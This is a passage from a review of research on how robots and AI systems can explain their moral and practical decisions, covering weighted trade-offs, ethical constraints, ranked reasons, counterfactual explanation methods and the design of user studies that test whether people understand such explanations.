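A listener who knows that v is 2 can infer that w is more than 25, because the robot would have taken route B if a collision had weighed less than that. The actual weight is 50, but a weight of 26 or 5,000 would have led to the same choice and the same explanation. A listener who doesn't know v learns even less. A robot that weighed a collision at 1, the same as a minute's delay, and an intrusion at 5 would also take route A and fill in the template with the same words.

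Comparing route A with a safer route gives an upper limit on w, the weight of a collision. Suppose that route C takes 14 minutes, has no risk of collision and involves one intrusion. Its weighted total is 16, so the robot rejects it too. Preferring A to C means that 12 + 0.02w is less than 14, so w is below 100. The listener now knows that the robot gives a collision a weight between 25 and 100.

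That range is still too wide for some predictions. The next day, the robot could have the option of a shortcut that saves 3 minutes and adds 0.05 expected collisions. A robot with a weight of 50 counts the extra risk as 2.5 minutes and takes the shortcut, while a robot with a weight of 90 counts it as 4.5 minutes and doesn't. Both would have chosen A the day before and explained it the same way. Someone who had heard only that saving 4 minutes wasn't worth the risk might well think that the robot with a weight of 50 puts safety first, when it will accept one more collision, on average, for every 50 minutes it saves.

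The robot could also report the threshold by saying it would have taken route B if its weight for a collision had been less than 25. The template of Sukkerd and colleagues doesn't include this. Such a statement supposes different weights, whereas a counterfactual explanation supposes a different situation and keeps the weights as they are.

### The test with cost profiles

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on a non-moral task in which a robot had to deliver a package while limiting its travel time, intrusiveness and collisions. They recruited 106 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States or Canada and had passed a qualification test. The researchers excluded seven for invalid answers, which left 49 in the control group and 50 in the group that received explanations.

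Each participant received one of 16 cost profiles, which put a dollar amount on each unit of each objective, such as $1 per second of travel. The participant then saw the robot's proposed route in each of three buildings and judged whether it was the best available for that profile. In half of the cases it was, and in the rest the robot had planned with different weights. Both groups saw each route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses of choosing each one.

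The 99 participants gave 297 answers. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper also describes participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect. It doesn't give raw percentages, but its regression coefficients imply the following rates for a typical participant and question.

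| Robot's route | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the profile | about 68% | about 89% |
| Not best for the profile | about 44% | about 75% |

Without explanations, people did no better than chance (50 per cent) at noticing that the robot's priorities differed from theirs, and they were about as confident in these cases as in the others. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4 (interval 0.09 to 0.74), from about 2.8 to 3.25. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into a score from −4 to +4 that rises with confidence in right answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72, so the added confidence did not come mainly from people who were wrong.

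This is good evidence that the explanations help people judge whether a plan suits them, but weaker evidence that people understood how the robot decides, because nobody had to estimate its weights or predict its next route. For a participant whose profile is $1 per minute, $20 per collision and $2 per intrusion, route A costs $14.40 and route B costs $14. Once the explanation has given her the figures for B, she can find the right answer with a calculator, which participants were allowed to use. A participant in the control group would have had to find route B on the map first. The benefit may therefore have come from seeing the alternatives, and a group that saw them without the robot's reasoning would have shown how much of it did.

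The program also shows the participant only some of the alternatives. If one of them is better for her, she knows that the robot's plan isn't her best option. Even if none is, a route that the program didn't show might be better.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) asked 100 people to rate how well they understood several kinds of explanation of a robot's route, again a non-moral decision. Ratings were higher when the robot gave a reason for a move, such as that it led to the shortest route, than when it only named the move. Explaining only the most important moves saved reading time but lowered the ratings. An explanation that combined all the features did not raise the ratings, although the researchers had expected it to. The ratings are people's opinions of their own understanding, which the study did not check with a prediction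 test.

Both methods also need a model of the robot's world to compute what each choice leads to. Many robots instead learn a policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and store it in a neural network. *TREX* (2026) notes that explanation methods for such systems typically assume a single reward and can't separate the objectives. It proposes generating examples of the robot's behaviour under different priorities and grouping them into recognisable segments. The experiments used simulated walking and swimming bodies, so the trade-offs were not moral.

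### Ethics as a limit on the plan

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, argue against including ethics in the weighted sum because small changes to the weights can change behaviour a great deal, and a single sum forces designers to measure moral and practical values on the same scale. Their system instead finds the policy that completes its task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. Formally, it maximises the value V of policy π subject to ρ(π), which is true if the policy satisfies the principle and false otherwise.

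In the office building, the designers might set a limit of 0.05 expected collisions and ask for the fastest route within that limit. The robot would then take route A, as the weighted robot did, but the true reason would be that route B exceeds the limit. If B took 5 minutes instead of 8, its weighted total would be 14 and the weighted robot would switch to it. The robot with the limit would still take A, because no saving of time could make B acceptable. If the designers banned any chance of a collision, the robot would have to take route C.

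A robot of this kind can truthfully cite its moral limit as the reason for a choice only if the limit changed that choice. If route B took 13 minutes, the robot would choose A for its speed alone, and "I avoided B because of the risk" would be a justification but not a faithful explanation. A program can check this by solving the problem again without the limit. Svegliato and colleagues compute a similar quantity, the "price of morality", which is the largest difference in value, across all states, between the best moral policy and the best policy without moral constraints. A price of zero means that the moral principle does not lower the value of the best policy in any state.

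They measured this price for a simulated self-driving car on three journeys, with three ways of stating the moral principle:

- The car may never enter a forbidden state. When the forbidden states were driving above the speed limit and driving at the limit among many pedestrians, the price was 21 to 28 per cent of the value of the unconstrained policy.
- The car may neglect its duties as long as the expected penalties stay within a tolerance. Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduced the price on the first journey from 16 to 8 per cent.
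- The car may do only what a model driver has done in the same state. The price was again 21 to 28 per cent when the model drivers were merely cautious, but rose to 94 per cent on one journey when they also avoided highways and crowded places.

The car with forbidden states and the car that copied cautious drivers gave up exactly the same amount of performance on every journey. This is expected, because both sets of rules lead to driving at the speed limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many. But the explanations for slowing down would have to differ. The first car slows down because its designers have forbidden the faster speed, and the second because none of the drivers it copied went faster. A passenger who knew these reasons could predict when the cars would behave differently. The second car has to avoid any situation for which it has no example, while the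 first can drive through it if no rule forbids that.

The version with a tolerance allows objectives to be weighed again, as long as the expected penalties stay within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 9, the car drove at the speed limit among many pedestrians on its first road and carefully afterwards. If a pedestrian on that road asked why, the only truthful answer would be that the car's expected penalties were still within the tolerance. That explains why the principle permitted the speed, but the pedestrian would hardly accept it as a reason.

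The user study in this paper tested seven developers, all experts in planning and robotics. Each had to make a car follow a set of moral requirements, once by changing its rewards and once by defining duties and a tolerance. All the policies built with duties met the requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of those built with rewards broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The task took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards. Seven people is a small sample, but if experts who choose the weights themselves can't foresee what a car will do, a passenger who is only told the weights probably can't either. The study did not test whether anyone could understand the car from an explanation.

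Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise argue that trade-offs are more transparent if designers state obligations in a formal logic instead of through rewards. Their programs check whether a policy meets its obligations and modify the policy if it doesn't. The paper illustrates the programs on small grid worlds and simplified models of neural policies. These examples can show that the programs work, but not that people find the results easier to follow.

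### Ranked reasons in place of weights

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that a moral reward assumes moral quality can be expressed as a number, and that an agent trained on it will lack an explicable justification for its actions. They propose instead a reason-based design, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* later developed into a working prototype. The example is again the drowning person and the bridge. The robot carrying a parcel across the bridge may push someone into the water if it doesn't wait. It decides what to do in four steps.

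1. The robot registers the morally relevant facts, for example that someone is on the bridge and someone else is drowning.
2. It applies the rules it has learned, each of which links a fact to an obligation, here to wait or to rescue.
3. It checks whether any next move is compatible with both obligations. If none is, the higher-ranked rule prevails.
4. A filter, called a shield, removes every move that is incompatible with the remaining obligations. The robot chooses among the rest according to its training for the delivery.

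The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge". If it waits while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because a person was drowning. The robot adds this as a rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it just acted on.

After this correction, the robot can truthfully explain that it went to the drowning person rather than waiting because it ranks rescue above keeping the bridge safe. Without the correction, it has no ranking and picks one of the two obligations at random. If it picks waiting, "because someone was on the bridge" is a true causal explanation, but it doesn't explain why the robot waited rather than attempting a rescue, which it also had a reason to do. The faithful answer is that it chose at random. A listener who heard only about the person on the bridge would expect the robot to wait next time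 as well.

In the 2025 prototype, when the robot has an obligation to rescue, a separately trained neural network takes control and steers it to the person in the water. The reasons therefore explain why the robot attempts a rescue, but not why it takes a particular path to the person.

The objection to weights seems too strong as a claim about explanation. A robot with weighted objectives can explain what it gave up and what it gained, as the trade-off method shows. It can't show that 50 was the right weight for a collision, but a reason-based robot can't show that its ranking is right either. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing actions justified by the reasons the agent has from actions justified by the reasons there really are.

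Ranked reasons are better for prediction because a ranking settles every later conflict between the same two reasons, whereas a comparison between two routes only narrows the range of possible weights. A ranking can do this because it ignores degrees, so the robot will put rescue first whether the person on the bridge is almost certain to fall or very unlikely to. According to the thesis behind the prototype, people's intuitions about such cases shift with these probabilities, so someone who knows the ranking may still expect the robot to wait when the danger on the bridge is great. Neither work tested this on people. Baum and colleagues left evaluation to future research, and the prototype learned its reasons from a rule-based program acting as the moral judge.

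## Finding what would have changed the decision

Someone who has just watched a robot make a choice may only want to know what would have made it do something else, rather than its general rule. To give this counterfactual explanation, a program has to change the robot's situation, keep its way of deciding the same, and work out what the robot would then have done. Researchers have developed ways of doing this for robots that greet visitors, drive cars and lead memory exercises. These are not moral decisions, but the calculations do not depend on whether a decision is moral.

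### Intervening on a causal model

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà describe a robot that stood in the entrance hall of a university building and tried to get people to talk to it. For each person in view, its software estimated how far away they were and whether they and the robot were looking at each other, and assigned a confidence value to its detection of their body. It calculated an engagement score from distance and gaze, then multiplied that score by the confidence value. The robot greeted the person with the highest result if that result was high enough. Otherwise, it made a general greeting.

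These dependencies form a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Arrows run from distance and gaze to engagement, and from engagement and confidence to the decision. To explain why the robot greeted person A, a program searches the model as follows.

1. It picks a variable, such as A's distance, and divides its range into a limited number of values.
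2. It sets the variable to each value in turn and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the decision.
3. It looks for a threshold that separates the values that keep the decision the same from those that change it.
4. It repeats this for every other variable.

If the robot would have greeted A at any distance under 3 metres but done something else at 3 metres or more, the explanation is that A was less than 3 metres away. The program puts this into a sentence and can add what the robot would have done otherwise.

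Forcing a variable to take a value is called an intervention and written Do(X = x). It cuts the arrows that lead into X, so the causes of X stay as they were, and passes the new value on to everything X affects. For example, moving A back to 5 metres lowers her engagement score, so the robot may greet B instead, but lowering the score directly does not change where A stands.

Many explanation programs vary the inputs instead. LIME, a widely used one, makes many random variations of an input and checks which features the output depends on. If such a program treated distance and engagement as separate entries in a list, it could change the distance without changing the engagement score. The decision would stay the same, because the robot's rule uses only engagement and confidence, and distance would seem not to matter. A program that learned from past records couldn't determine whether the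 robot responds to distance or engagement, because the two are correlated in the records.

This matters for moral decisions too. Suppose a hospital robot goes to a patient whose heart monitor is sounding an alarm. In the records, patients whose alarms are silent are nearly always healthy. With a causal model, we can silence the alarm while the patient's heart is still failing and see whether the robot responds to the patient's condition or only to the alarm.

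The search misses some changes because it requires a single threshold between one decision and the other. For example, a rescue robot might be able to wade through shallow water and float across deep water, but get stuck at depths in between. If the water is shallow and the robot sets off, a moderate rise would have kept it from going, but a large rise would not. No single depth separates going from staying, so the program would report nothing about the water.

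### Simulating other ways a drive could have gone

A fixed causal diagram of traffic is hard to draw because which vehicles affect each other changes from moment to moment. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that needs only a simulator that can predict, with probabilities, how traffic might continue from a given moment. If a passenger asks why her self-driving car changed lanes, CEMA generates an explanation in five steps.

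1. It rolls the record back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which the traffic, including the car itself, could have continued from there.
3. It marks each simulation according to whether the car changes lanes in it.
4. It describes each simulation by simple features, such as "vehicle 1 slows down" or "vehicle 1 is faster than us". It does this separately for the time before the lane change and the time from then on.
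5. It fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from the features whether the lane change happens, and ranks the features by their weight in the formula.

The ranking follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives fairly similar to what happened and noticing which factors go with the outcome.

CEMA finds the purpose of the lane change by comparing the simulations in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't. It compares results such as travel time, acceleration and collisions, and puts the one that differs most first. In the example, the car explains that changing lanes will shorten the journey. When the passenger asks why, it adds that the vehicle in front will be slower, and then that this vehicle will brake and turn right. Gyevnar and colleagues also tried a version with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most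 of them irrelevant, and CEMA still found the same main causes.

CEMA simulates alternatives, but these answers are only causal explanations. The passenger gets a counterfactual explanation if she asks a what-if question. In another scenario, the car turns onto a main road in front of vehicle 3, which has stopped. If a passenger asks what the car would have done if vehicle 3 had gone straight on, the answer is that it would have slowed down and given way.

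Ranking causes by how strongly they correlate with the action is less reliable than intervening on them one at a time. If two features nearly always occur together in the simulations, the formula may give weight to the wrong one. Comparing purposes has a weakness that matters more for ethics, because it leaves out anything that stays the same in all the simulations. In one scenario, the car enters a junction without stopping, and its explanation is that stopping would have made the journey longer. The explanation doesn't mention collisions because there would have been none either way. The passenger might conclude that the car puts speed before safety, when it may have driven on only because it was safe to do so. She has to ask separately about the risk of a collision to find this out.

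### Behaviour trees and agents with goals

Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly from left to right. Some branches continue only if the previous step succeeded, and others only if it failed. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a program that turns such a tree into a causal model. For each step, the model records whether the robot carried it out, how it ended and which action the robot chose. The designers add what they know about the world, such as that a confused person is less engaged. The model keeps separate copies of a variable for different moments because the robot's actions may change the variable's value.

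In one example, a robot leads a memory exercise in which a person has to reproduce a sequence of symbols. The person gets it wrong and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why the robot ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The program ignores all variables that could not have affected the decision. It tries all the alternative values of each remaining variable, one variable at a time, and keeps the changes that would have led the robot to repeat the sequence. The robot explains that it stopped because the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The true threshold may lie anywhere between these numbers, because frustration is continuous and the program tries only some of its values.

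If no single change is enough, the program tries changing two variables together, then three, up to a set limit. The caregiver can also trace the decision back to earlier events by asking why the frustration level was 0.8.

The researchers tested the program on simulated sessions of this exercise. They changed one thing about the simulated person, such as making her very frustrated, and asked for an explanation at the first point where the robot behaved differently. The robot's behaviour changed in 196 sessions, and in all of them the program's explanations included the variable the researchers had altered. But the program returned about ten explanations on average and as many as 37, so the test doesn't show that it can single out the true cause. The causal model also matched the rules of the simulation, whereas a real robot's designers may leave an arrow out of the model, which could cause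 the program to miss an explanation.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the alternative named in the question to shorten the answer. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans that it has committed to. In the example, an agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card to get some from the kitchen. If someone simply asks why it fetched the card, it lists six factors:

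- it wanted coffee from the kitchen;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out;
- it would rather use its own card than a colleague's;
- it prefers coffee from the kitchen to coffee from a shop.

When asked why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program keeps only two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use it. The program removes the others because they don't affect the choice between the cards. For example, Ann's absence helps explain why the agent went to the kitchen, but either card would have worked there.

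Winikoff's answers are contrastive rather than counterfactual. He treats the two kinds of question as distinct, but *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of research on robots that explain themselves, groups them together. A contrastive answer can still show where to look for a counterfactual. One of the two remaining factors is that the agent had its own card. Without that card, the agent would presumably have fetched the colleague's.

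### Changing what the robot did earlier

Counterfactual explanations of loan decisions change the facts in an application. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this definition of a counterfactual doesn't carry over to a robot that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. Such a robot pursues goals through a sequence of actions, and its present situation depends partly on what it did earlier. A counterfactual can therefore also change those earlier actions.

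*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares several methods for explaining such decisions. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for other actions that would have put the system in a situation where it decides differently. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to such a situation. GANterfactual-RL alters the situation directly, using a neural network that learns to turn situations in which the system does one thing into realistic ones in which it does another.

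The researchers tried these methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, in which a learned policy decides how many bikes to move and where. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 of 100 selected decisions. Only 82 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were physically plausible, meaning for example that no station held more bikes than it had room for. The methods that search through actions scored 100 per cent because they consider only situations that the simulation can reach. But they were much slower. RACCER-Advance took 35 seconds per explanation and RACCER-Rewind took 71, while GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond after many hours of training. The test accepted any change in the policy's action, so it doesn't show how well the methods find situations that would lead to one particular alternative.

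### A rescue with more than one true answer

Suppose a rescue robot has time to reach only one of two sites. Three people are trapped at site A, and the robot has a 0.4 chance of saving each of them. One person is trapped at site B, and the robot has a 0.9 chance of saving them. The robot goes to the site where the expected number of people saved is higher. This number is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 at A and 0.9 at B, so the robot goes to A.

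| Change in the situation | Expected saved at A | Expected saved at B | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.9 | A |
| Chance at A is 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.9 | B |
| Two people at A | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| Two people at B | 1.2 | 1.8 | B |
| Chance at B is 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |

The robot would have gone to B if 3p had been less than 0.9, where p is the chance of saving each person at A. It can truthfully explain that it would have gone to B if p had been below 0.3, or that it would have done so if there had been only two people at A.

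These explanations teach people different things. Someone who hears only about the chance of rescue learns that the chance matters, but may think the robot never attempts a rescue with a chance below 0.3. He would expect it to choose one person with a 0.9 chance over ten people with a 0.2 chance each. The robot would go to the ten, because it would save two of them on average. Someone who hears only about the number of people learns that the number matters, but may think the robot chooses A only when at least three people are there. She would expect it to leave two people with a 0.5 chance each, but it would go to them, because the expected number saved is 1.0 at A and 0.9 at the alternative. Hearing both explanations needn't correct either mistake, because a robot that required at least three people and at least a 0.3 chance would fit both.

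A search through past actions could add another true answer. Suppose the robot had spent the previous hour clearing the road to A, which raised the chance there from 0.25 to 0.4. If it hadn't cleared the road, it would have gone to B. People who hear this can ask whether the robot should have cleared that road, a question that the other two explanations don't raise.

### Choosing which change to report

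A program that finds many true counterfactuals needs a way to choose among them. The behaviour-tree program guarantees that every change it reports would have led to the alternative in the question, and that changing fewer variables would not have been enough. Love and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check whether a change is plausible or whether anyone could make it, and suggest adding filters for this.

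Preferring few changes keeps an explanation short, but it doesn't settle whether the rescue robot should report the chance or the number of people, because each is a single variable. Preferring the smallest change doesn't settle it either. The chance would drop by about a quarter, from 0.4 to just under 0.3, and the number of people by a third, from three to two. But there is no natural scale for comparing a lower chance with one fewer person, so whoever sets the scale decides which explanation people hear.

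Plausibility also means something different for moral decisions than for loans. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that a counterfactual with unrealistic changes wastes the time of people who try to follow it as advice. Nobody can follow "if the person at B had been a child" as advice, but it may be very informative, since the next rescue may involve a child. For a moral decision, a change is plausible enough if it describes a case that could arise. A counterfactual in which a station has more bikes than it can hold is implausible even by this standard.

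None of these methods has a criterion for moral relevance. A good one would favour changes that affect how people judge the decision, including changes that ought to make no difference. For example, if a learned policy would have sent the robot to B had the people at A been elderly, people need to know that, because the designers never meant age to count. A more obvious criterion, preferring variables that appear in the robot's moral principle, would have the robot mention the number of people before the state of its battery, but it could hide the worst faults, such as this one.

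Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) provide some evidence on which explanations people want in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They surveyed 33 students, researchers and other academics about a household robot that did unexpected things in a kitchen. In one case, the user asked it to load cups into the dishwasher, and it went to open the dishwasher before picking up any cups. Participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

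| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key factors in the situation | 4.38 |
| The key factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

This suggests that a robot should mention only the facts that mattered. But the low rating for goals may not apply to moral decisions. The kitchen user had set the task and already knew its goal, whereas a bystander at a rescue doesn't know whether the robot is trying to save as many people as possible or to be as sure as possible of saving someone. None of the six explanations was counterfactual, and the ratings show what people found useful, not what they understood.

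People in the survey were also more likely to want an explanation when the robot surprised them. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the robot explain an action only if the user wouldn't expect it to follow the previous one, and treat that action as expected from then on. This is sensible for dishwashers, but a rescue robot that worked this way might explain leaving someone behind only the first time it did so.

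### How a true answer can mislead

Some explanations cite variables that mean little to the people hearing them. The greeting robot could explain that it spoke to nobody in particular because it "was not confident in my detection of Person A's skeleton". The rescue robot could truthfully say that it would have gone to B if the expected value of A had been below 0.9, but a bystander would learn little from this without knowing how the robot calculates expected value. The follow-up questions in the behaviour-tree method would help, because they lead from the expected value to the number of people and their chances.

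Intervening on an abstract variable can also produce odd situations. If the program raises someone's engagement score directly, her distance and gaze stay the same, so she may be highly engaged while standing far away and looking elsewhere. The resulting decision is correct according to the model, but a listener may find the situation hard to picture.

A counterfactual can also wrongly suggest that the robot wanted to choose differently. The greeting robot might speak to person A and explain that it would have chosen person C if C's engagement had been very high. Love and colleagues point out that some people may think it would rather have talked to C and had to settle for A. Similarly, relatives of the person at B may hear "I would have gone to B if there had been only two people at A" as a sign of reluctance, when the robot only compared two numbers.

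The most serious omission is the chance of saving the person at B. Even if that rescue had been certain, the robot would still have gone to A, because the expected number saved there, 1.2, is more than 1. A search for changes that would alter the decision therefore leaves this chance out. Yet many people would object to the robot passing up a certain rescue when it might save nobody at A. If the three outcomes at A are independent, the probability of saving nobody there is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at B.

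A program could report this in an "even if" sentence, such as "Even if I had been certain to save the person at B, I would have gone to A." It would then have to choose from all the facts that made no difference to the decision, including the colour of the robot's paint, and the number of variables changed would not help it choose.

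## Testing whether an explanation has been understood

Researchers test whether people understand a machine's explanations by showing them some of its decisions, with explanations, and then asking them questions about the machine. They have to decide what to measure, which groups to compare, which cases to ask about, how to score the answers and how many people to recruit.

### Choosing the measure

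*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three tests that need only simplified tasks and ordinary participants. In forward simulation, people are given an explanation and an input and predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they are also given the output and say what would need to change for the system to produce a different one. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations, which measures preference rather than understanding.

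In a forward simulation test, people predict a machine's decisions after seeing its explanations. The cases they predict have to differ from the cases the machine explained, because many explanations directly reveal the output. For example, a robot that explains why it may not pull a lever has already given its verdict on that case. Hase and Bansal (2020) make this point in *Evaluating Explainable AI* and note that three earlier studies had used the same cases for both explanation and prediction.

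Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared people's predictions of a machine's decisions with their descriptions of its rule. Participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI classified each curve by whether one part of it contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured band was meant to mark that part. Among those who saw fully accurate bands, 23 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the test cases correctly. Only 12 of them named the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words.

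A what-if question is an easier version of counterfactual simulation. Researchers describe a change and ask participants what the machine would do, for example whether a robot that pulled the lever would still have pulled it with three people on the side track. A right answer shows that participants know how the changed factor affects the machine's decision in similar cases. The question must not repeat the explanation. If the robot has explained that it would have left the lever alone with six people on the side track, asking about six would test only memory, so researchers can ask about eight, which requires an inference. They can also ask about a factor that the robot ignores, such as the age of the people on the track.

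Researchers can test whether people can identify the cause of a decision by asking them to state it in their own words or choose it from a list. Free answers are hard to mark. In a study by Baer and colleagues, two people coded 200 of them and at first agreed on 86.5 per cent, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. A list is easier to mark but may suggest reasons that participants wouldn't have thought of. Either way, the question should be about a decision that the robot hasn't explained, because otherwise people can repeat the explanation.

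Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure to collect, and Chen and colleagues relied on it for their robot routes. Ratings are worth collecting, but they show whether people feel that they understand, so they can't replace a prediction test. When the bands in the curve experiment were only 55 per cent accurate, people predicted 53 per cent of cases correctly, which is close to guessing, but 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly.

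When people fail a prediction test, either they misunderstood the explanation or the explanation misdescribed the machine. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) therefore treats simulation tests as evidence about both intelligibility and faithfulness. Researchers can separate the two if they know the machine's rule, as they do when its moral principle is a formula. They can then ensure that every explanation is faithful, so any failure comes from how people understood it.

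A sensible experiment would mainly test how well people predict the machine's decisions in new cases, and would include some what-if questions. Participants would state the rule only afterwards, because asking for it earlier might prompt them to look for one.

### Choosing the comparison groups

Suppose the robot is utilitarian and has pulled the lever. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups.

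| Group | What people learn about the robot's decision |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Description | "I pulled the lever." |
| Causal explanation | "I pulled the lever because there were five people on the main track and one on the side track." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "I would have left the lever alone if there had been six people on the side track, not one." |

The group that gets no explanation shows what people already expect of the machine. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked people which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 pictures. Without explanations, people expected the correct label 73 per cent of the time, although the classifier had got only 30 of the pictures right. They seem to have assumed that it would label the pictures as they would. Explanations raised the share of right predictions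 by 14 percentage points for the pictures the classifier got wrong, but did not raise it for those it got right.

People may also expect a robot to share their morality. If they do, and they are like the volunteers whom Awad and colleagues surveyed, about four in five will predict that a utilitarian robot pulls the lever before hearing anything about it. If 80 per cent of people in an experiment predicted this correctly after an explanation, the explanation would seem to have worked. Researchers could find out that it had made no difference only by including a group that received no explanation.

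The description group is included because people can learn from a decision even without being given a reason. If a robot lets five people die to spare one, for example, they can work out that it can't be a utilitarian that values every life equally. Comparing this group with the causal group shows what the reason adds. Love and colleagues used a description as their only control, as did Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) in *Features of Explainability*. Krarup and colleagues had no group without an explanation and compared the explanations with one another.

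The causal and counterfactual explanations in the table have 19 words each. If one were longer, people might do worse with it because they had more to read, or better because they spent more time on it. In Love and colleagues' experiment, the counterfactual group read the causal sentence and then a second sentence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the counterfactual and the extra text. Warren and colleagues used single sentences to explain the judgments of an app that decided whether drivers had drunk too much. One group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and another read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.

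Explanations of equal length may differ in how much information they give. The counterfactual about six people covers two situations, the real one and the imagined one, while the causal explanation covers only the real one. Researchers could add a group that receives causal explanations of two real decisions. If this group predicts as well as the counterfactual group, the benefit came from learning about a second situation rather than from the counterfactual wording.

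Hase and Bansal tested the same students twice instead of using separate control groups. The students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted new cases, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. This design needs fewer people because differences in ability cancel out. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students had also seen every example a second time. Comparing them with a group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much studying them a second time helped.

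### Choosing the test cases

In a prediction test about a moral machine, people can be right for the wrong reason. They may answer from their own morality, or they may have in mind a principle that differs from the machine's but happens to give the same verdict.

Asking people to set their own views aside doesn't guarantee that they will. Cases are informative when the machine's verdict differs from most people's, as when a do-no-harm robot lets the five die. But if every case were like this, people could score full marks by predicting the opposite of what they would do themselves. Hase and Bansal faced a similar problem with ordinary classifiers, where people can predict outputs correctly by guessing the true answer. They solved it by including equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. For moral decisions, researchers could first ask a separate sample what the right choice is in each case,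 then pick equal numbers of cases in which the machine agrees and disagrees with the majority. Someone who always gives the majority's answer will then get half of them right. Participants can also give their own verdicts after making their predictions, so that researchers can see who simply predicted what they would choose themselves.

Researchers can tell the principles apart only if they work out beforehand what each one implies. The table is based on the assumptions that every life has the same value, that the designers class pushing and lying as bad actions, and that the lie itself harms nobody.

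| New case | Act-deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one man off a bridge to save five people | Don't push | Push | Don't push |
| Divert a trolley from two people towards three | Either | Don't divert | Don't divert |
| Tell a lie that saves five people | Don't lie | Lie | Either |

The bridge case can't show whether someone has understood a deontological robot or mistaken it for a do-no-harm robot, because both refuse to push. But it is the only test case that Krarup and colleagues used. The case with two and three people separates deontology from the other two principles but doesn't separate those two from each other. The case about lying separates all three, but it needs an answer option for "either", and people have to know that the designers class lying as bad. Otherwise, someone who understands the principle may still answer wrongly because they guessed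 wrong about how the designers class lying.

The same reasoning applies to robots that weigh objectives. For example, a question about the office robot's shortcut tests whether people know roughly how much weight the robot gives to a collision, unlike a question about a route it would take almost regardless of that weight.

A test with several cases is better than a test with one, because a single dilemma may be unusually easy or hard. Warren and colleagues prepared two sets of 40 cases. Half of each group learned from the first set and took the test on the second, and the other half did the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't be mistaken for learning.

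### Scoring the answers

A guesser is right half the time on average when a question has two possible answers, and a quarter of the time when it has four. On 20 two-answer questions, guessing alone produces 15 or more right answers about 2 per cent of the time. A score of 15 is therefore a reasonable sign that a particular person has learned something, though among 170 guessers three or four would still reach it.

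An average score can hide differences in how well participants understood an explanation. In Baer and colleagues' study, the group that saw fully accurate bands had a mean score of 69 per cent, but the scores fell into two clusters, one near chance and one well above it. The mean is therefore not evidence that the typical participant had understood a little.

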